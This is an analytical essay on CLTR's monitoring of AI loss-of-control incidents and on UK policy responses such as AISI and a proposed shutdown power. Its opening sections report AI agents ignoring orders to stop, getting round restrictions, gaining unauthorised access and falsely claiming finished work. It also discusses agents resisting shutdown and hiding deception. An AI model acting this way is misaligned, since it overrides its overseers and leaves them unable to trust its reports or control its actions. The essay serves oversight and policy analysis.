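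To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Claude was chosen from nine candidates using the same posts, which probably raised its score a little.

The behaviours included ignoring orders to stop, getting round restrictions, gaining unauthorised access and falsely claiming to have finished work. Many of the 698 incidents involve only misalignment or only covertness, so the paper calls them "scheming-related". Of the 698, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse and, according to the paper, incompetence might explain the more serious cases better than scheming.

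The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Wider use of AI agents might explain the increase, though, since several popular agents came out during those months. If 65 incidents came from a million tasks and 319 came from 4.9 million, agents would be misbehaving about as often as before. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the number of tasks, so the paper cannot give a true rate. Publicity could also have taught people what to look for and made them more likely to post good evidence.

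The posts are also hard to verify, since people can fake screenshots or leave out what they told the system to do. X has a disproportionate number of technology workers, many of whom cannot share what happens at work. The posts contain little information about how developers use their own models internally, although *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an earlier proposal for this kind of monitoring, treated internal use as one of two main places to look. Users can only post deception they have spotted, so the count might fall if models became better at hiding what they do.

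METR, which tests AI systems, was more selective in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, choosing 18 cases from its own evaluations and 24 from public sources. The collection is of little use for measuring trends, but METR does assess how close the worst cases came to an agent setting itself up outside human control. It thinks agents that could survive a determined effort to shut them down are well beyond anything it has observed.

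The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, bringing the total for the year to more than 1,600, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The researchers said that most of the incidents had caused no significant harm but that a growing proportion showed more severe deception.

The comparison with June makes the rise look steeper than it has been over the year. The paper already reported 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the earlier growth had continued, there would have been more than 1,500 in July. Unless the Observatory changed its method, the count grew very fast over the winter and then much more slowly, with a dip in June.

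Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticise existing incident databases for relying on the news, and the way one database recorded the July figures illustrates the problem. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the Observatory's 300-odd incidents in a single entry based on press coverage.

### From misalignment to detection, ownership and response

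*Future Proof* had treated misalignment mainly as a matter for researchers. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of CLTR's AI page, CLTR published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* on 3 February 2026, a day after it introduced the Observatory. Civil servants can ask whether anyone would notice a failure, who would be in charge and what that person could do, even though they cannot fix a model's goals themselves.

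The Observatory is CLTR's contribution to detection. CLTR compares it to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be unreliable, but officials can use a sudden cluster to decide where to look. CLTR wants AI safety institutes and developers to invest in more monitoring of this kind. It runs the prototype, so it has an interest in recommending this, but it also asks for developers' internal data, which would resolve many of the doubts about its own figures.

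It is less clear who would lead the response. In the electricity example, the energy department would lead on the power cut. The National Cyber Security Centre leads on defending the country against cyber threats, according to Parliament's research office, POST. However, it might not regard a malfunctioning agent as an attack. Loss of control was on DSIT's AI risk register in February 2026. Andy Burnham's government has since reorganised departments and put a new AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the Prime Minister, in charge of AISI, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*. This brings the experts closer to the centre of government, but it does not settle who would take charge in the electricity example.

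Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a range of options for responding to an incident, from meeting with the developer to using emergency powers if the incident threatens national security or critical infrastructure. They are most concerned about speed. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency team may need to know within hours or even minutes. Alongside the July figures, the Observatory called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and on governments to take powers to restrict AI services temporarily when a severe incident occurs.

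## Has this changed UK policy, and does working from the inside pay off?

Founders Pledge gives the fullest list of CLTR's successes, crediting it with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, a longer time horizon for the NSRA and a new exercise on chronic risks. Founders Pledge made these claims while recommending CLTR to donors. It has its own reputation to protect, but it presumably relied heavily on what CLTR told it, and it does not estimate what officials would have done anyway. According to Longterm Wiki, CLTR also highlights its influence on British and international policy in its 2023 annual report, but this is the charity's own account.

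### Four claims of influence

Founders Pledge says the NSRA's time horizon grew from two years to five. The Cabinet Office now gives it as "two to five years", because the NSRA still looks only two years ahead for malicious acts. The change was partly a return to older practice, since the 2017 National Risk Register also looked five years ahead.

CLTR had called for a better NSRA in *Future Proof*, and so had others. The Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method, and the House of Lords committee examined the same problem. Some of CLTR's influence may have come through that committee, because Ord gave evidence to it, but so did many other witnesses.

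Extending the assessment period from two years to five does little to raise the scores of the risks CLTR cares about most. A risk that stays constant from year to year becomes about 2.5 times as likely to occur within the period, but each likelihood threshold is five times the one below it, so the score can rise by one point at most. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century works out to about 0.21% in two years and 0.53% in five, and both score 2.

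CLTR and the Lords committee had both complained that the system neglected the long term. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the government announced that it would treat chronic risks separately, as the UK Government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* notes. That page also describes a Foresight project, since paused, on how long-term trends affect acute risks, so officials had their own interest in the subject.

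The exercise put AI in the official *Chronic Risks Analysis*, but it also gave officials a reason to leave AI out of the National Risk Register. If CLTR helped bring the exercise about, it also helped create the obstacle it complained of in 2023.

Founders Pledge says that the Ministry of Defence adopted many of CLTR's recommendations in its defence AI strategy and described AI as a potential extreme risk. The timing is consistent with this, since the strategy came out a year after *Future Proof*. In the strategy, the ministry promised to keep human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. CLTR had wanted AI kept out of nuclear command altogether, but this promise would allow AI to advise the person who decides.

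The ministry had other examples to follow. In March 2021 an American commission on AI and national security had urged the US government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and NATO adopted principles for responsible military AI that October. Drafts from before and after CLTR's comments would show what the comments changed, but they are not public.

Founders Pledge makes its strongest claim for CLTR's influence about the Biological Security Strategy, which it says "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". In 2021, CLTR had asked for a single body responsible for preparing for all biological threats. The government instead gave the Cabinet Office a coordinating role and left much of the work with several departments.

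The government would probably have written a new biosecurity strategy after Covid-19 anyway, since the previous one dated from 2018 and a parliamentary committee had called for stronger leadership on biosecurity in December 2020. CLTR could still have influenced its contents. The strategy was still in use in July 2026, when the Cabinet Office reported progress on all 15 of its outcomes.

### What became of the 2021 recommendations

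The table compares the main AI and risk management proposals in *Future Proof* with what exists in 2026. "Adopted" means that the government now does roughly what CLTR proposed, whatever the reason.

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | AISI tests leading models and publishes findings on their abilities | Adopted |
| Recruit AI specialists | AISI has hired researchers from leading AI companies | Adopted |
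| Give free computing power to AI safety and other useful research | Researchers can apply for free time on public supercomputers | Adopted |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Ministers promise human political control but do not rule out AI | Partly adopted |
| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | A Lords committee found in 2023 that the government had no working definition | Not adopted |
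| Improve the NSRA | Longer horizon for hazards, outside challenge, and several scenarios per risk under review | Partly adopted |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer with power over departments | A Cabinet Office directorate coordinates, but departments still own their risks | Partly adopted |
| Create an independent institute to audit risk planning for Parliament | The government has piloted panels of outside experts | Not adopted |

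The government has been more willing to gather expertise than to give anyone power over ministers. Every proposal it adopted in full put people or computers to work on AI. It has been slowest to act on the three lines of defence.

The panels of outside experts come closest to the third line, the audit. They will examine plans for the most severe crises, and the Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025. But the Cabinet Office convenes the panels, so they lack the independence CLTR wanted. The Covid-19 Inquiry, which has far more public authority than a think tank, also recommended an independent statutory body in 2024. The government presents another reform, a ministerial committee on resilience set up in July 2024, as part of its response to the inquiry.

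Similar names can make CLTR's influence look greater than it was. The Risk Vulnerability Tool in the 2025 Resilience Action Plan estimates how many people a disaster would hit especially hard, whereas the vulnerability assessment CLTR proposed would have had officials examine how well safeguards would hold. Britain also now has five Chief Resilience Officers, but they lead local forums and have no authority over Whitehall departments.

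The plan's other measures are mostly for emergencies in general. For example, the UK Government says its new Resilience Academy can train up to 4,000 people a year. The Cabinet Office's 2026 implementation report has only one paragraph on AI, which does not mention loss of control.

AISI is the largest change in UK AI policy, and CLTR called for much of its work two years before it existed. But ministers set up its predecessor in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a leading political issue. ChatGPT probably did more than CLTR to prompt AISI's creation, though CLTR may have helped officials decide what it should do.

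### People and money

Jade Leung, who sat on CLTR's board in 2021 and co-wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, later joined AISI. AISI also paid for CLTR's Observatory prototype. These links show that CLTR has access to officials who work on AI safety, but not that those officials changed any policy as a result. Leung's experience at OpenAI would explain AISI's interest in her at least as well as her seat on CLTR's board, and AISI may have funded the Observatory because it wanted the data.

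### The missing AI bill and the shutdown power

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced the bill that CLTR hoped would contain the emergency powers CLTR had proposed. MPs who wanted such powers therefore turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers.

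Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who wants a last-resort shutdown power, proposed a new clause covering data centres and the AI systems they run. By 3 June 2026, eleven other MPs (seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent) had signed it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Ministers could have used the power only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to essential services would have counted as catastrophic. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

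Sobel told MPs that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament. The text only weakly supports this, because it required that the AI system already be available to many people in Britain or to essential services, and that a network be compromised. A company could have trained a dangerous system in private without meeting either condition.

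The Commons debated Sobel's clause on 16 June alongside many other proposed changes, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. MPs voted on three of the others and rejected them all, but did not vote on Sobel's. They then passed the Bill without a division, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

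Peers took up the idea in September and called it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office rejected it within days. A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, quoting the BBC). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about superintelligence, also thought a British kill switch would do little to protect anyone.

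Both are right about a superintelligence built in America, but they are less convincing about a faulty agent in a British power network, where blocking the model would help even if it kept running abroad. Ministers may have partly accepted this. A week before the rejection, they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

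In October the government proposed its own AI amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader powers in what appears to be the same clause. Ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. A developer could be covered simply because a British energy company used its model.

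This is close to CLTR's demand that ministers be able to compel AI companies to hand over information. CLTR had also argued for better incident reporting since 2024, but by the time ministers acted, others were calling for it too. In February 2026 the Conservatives proposed that companies should report new kinds of AI failure, including ones they had prevented, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). In June MPs considered a proposal to send technical information about AI incidents to AISI within 72 hours. The Hugging Face breach in July gave ministers another reason to act.

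Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers very late, with little time for scrutiny, and that British companies depend on quick access to foreign models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The same objection would apply to many of CLTR's proposals.

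The Bill is not yet law, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would require companies to make a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, including some incidents that have not yet disrupted any service. Much of the detail on AI will come later, through regulations and consultation with industry.

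A dedicated AI bill looks further away. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. CLTR's wider legal proposals therefore depend on other countries as well as on ministers.

### What insiders gain

The best argument for CLTR's approach is that officials write most policy between elections, often on subjects that few voters follow. A think tank that knows their timetable can offer usable text while a strategy is still being drafted. CLTR was also cheap, as Founders Pledge counted only nine staff when it recommended the organisation. A team that small need not change very much to justify its cost, particularly if it improves plans for disasters that could kill millions.

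Resilience also suits politicians of different parties. Conservative ministers began the UK Government's separate analysis of chronic risks, and Labour ministers published it in 2025 with a foreword that partly blamed the damage from Covid-19 on years of underinvestment in public services. Both parties could use the same technical work to support their own political arguments. AISI has also continued under three prime ministers, though its name and remit have changed.

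It is hard to know how much of this survival comes from CLTR's choice of words. Civil servants carry many projects from one government to the next, and no party wants to oppose preparing for emergencies.

### What the approach may cost

If a warning is easy for officials to accept, they may respond with only modest measures. CLTR left loss of control out of its response to the 2023 register, and the register still has no entry for it. CLTR has since become blunter, and by 2026 it was using "loss of control" in the titles of its work. Officials might not have listened to CLTR in 2026 if it had been this blunt in 2021, but nobody can test this.

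Insiders also depend on officials' goodwill. CLTR can explain why an AI bill is urgent, but it cannot make a delay politically damaging for the minister responsible. Taking money from AISI could make CLTR more reluctant to criticise the government, though there is little sign of this so far. Shaffer Shane's remark to TIME about levers that are not attached to anything, for example, was fairly harsh.

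Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a different criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars dominated the study of existential risk and that decisions about humanity's future needed much more democratic input. They were criticising the field rather than CLTR in particular, but their argument clearly applies to private advice to officials. The public cannot see which sentences of the defence strategy came from CLTR, or object to them before they become policy.

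CLTR can answer that ministers still make the decisions, that companies lobby them too, and that it publishes its main proposals. This is a good defence of *Future Proof*, which anyone can read and dispute. It is a weaker defence of CLTR's comments on unpublished drafts, but CLTR could strengthen it by releasing those comments once a strategy is published.

Security language may also push other harms aside. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was deeply concerned that the AI Security Institute's remit now explicitly excluded bias.

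CLTR did not make that decision, and its 2024 paper on incident reporting had covered discrimination and benefits being wrongly stopped. There is also a case for letting a small institute concentrate on the most severe dangers and leaving discrimination to other regulators, but many of them lack the expertise to deal with it. By 2025 CLTR itself was concentrating on "AI security incidents", a term that hardly covers a system that treats thousands of people slightly unfairly.

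### The public alternative

ControlAI, a London campaign group, takes almost the opposite approach. It tells politicians and the public that AI could cause human extinction, and it wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign statement, which mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

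This shows that many politicians will sign a statement containing language that CLTR's early work kept out of its executive summary, but not that they would vote for a ban, which is more than the statement calls for.

ControlAI also hosts a copy of Sobel's amendment on its website, which shows its interest in the shutdown power but not that it wrote the clause. The campaign's gains are easy to see because politicians sign statements in public, but it has not obtained a ban or a shutdown law. CLTR has not obtained its AI bill either, and its gains, which are harder to see, probably lie in the wording of strategies and the design of risk assessments.

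The two approaches may help each other. A minister who has just refused to build a kill switch may see powers to inspect and test AI models as a comfortable compromise, and an official who has read CLTR's papers will have some idea of how to draft those powers. The order of events in autumn 2026 fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if ministers were reacting to that summer's AI incidents.
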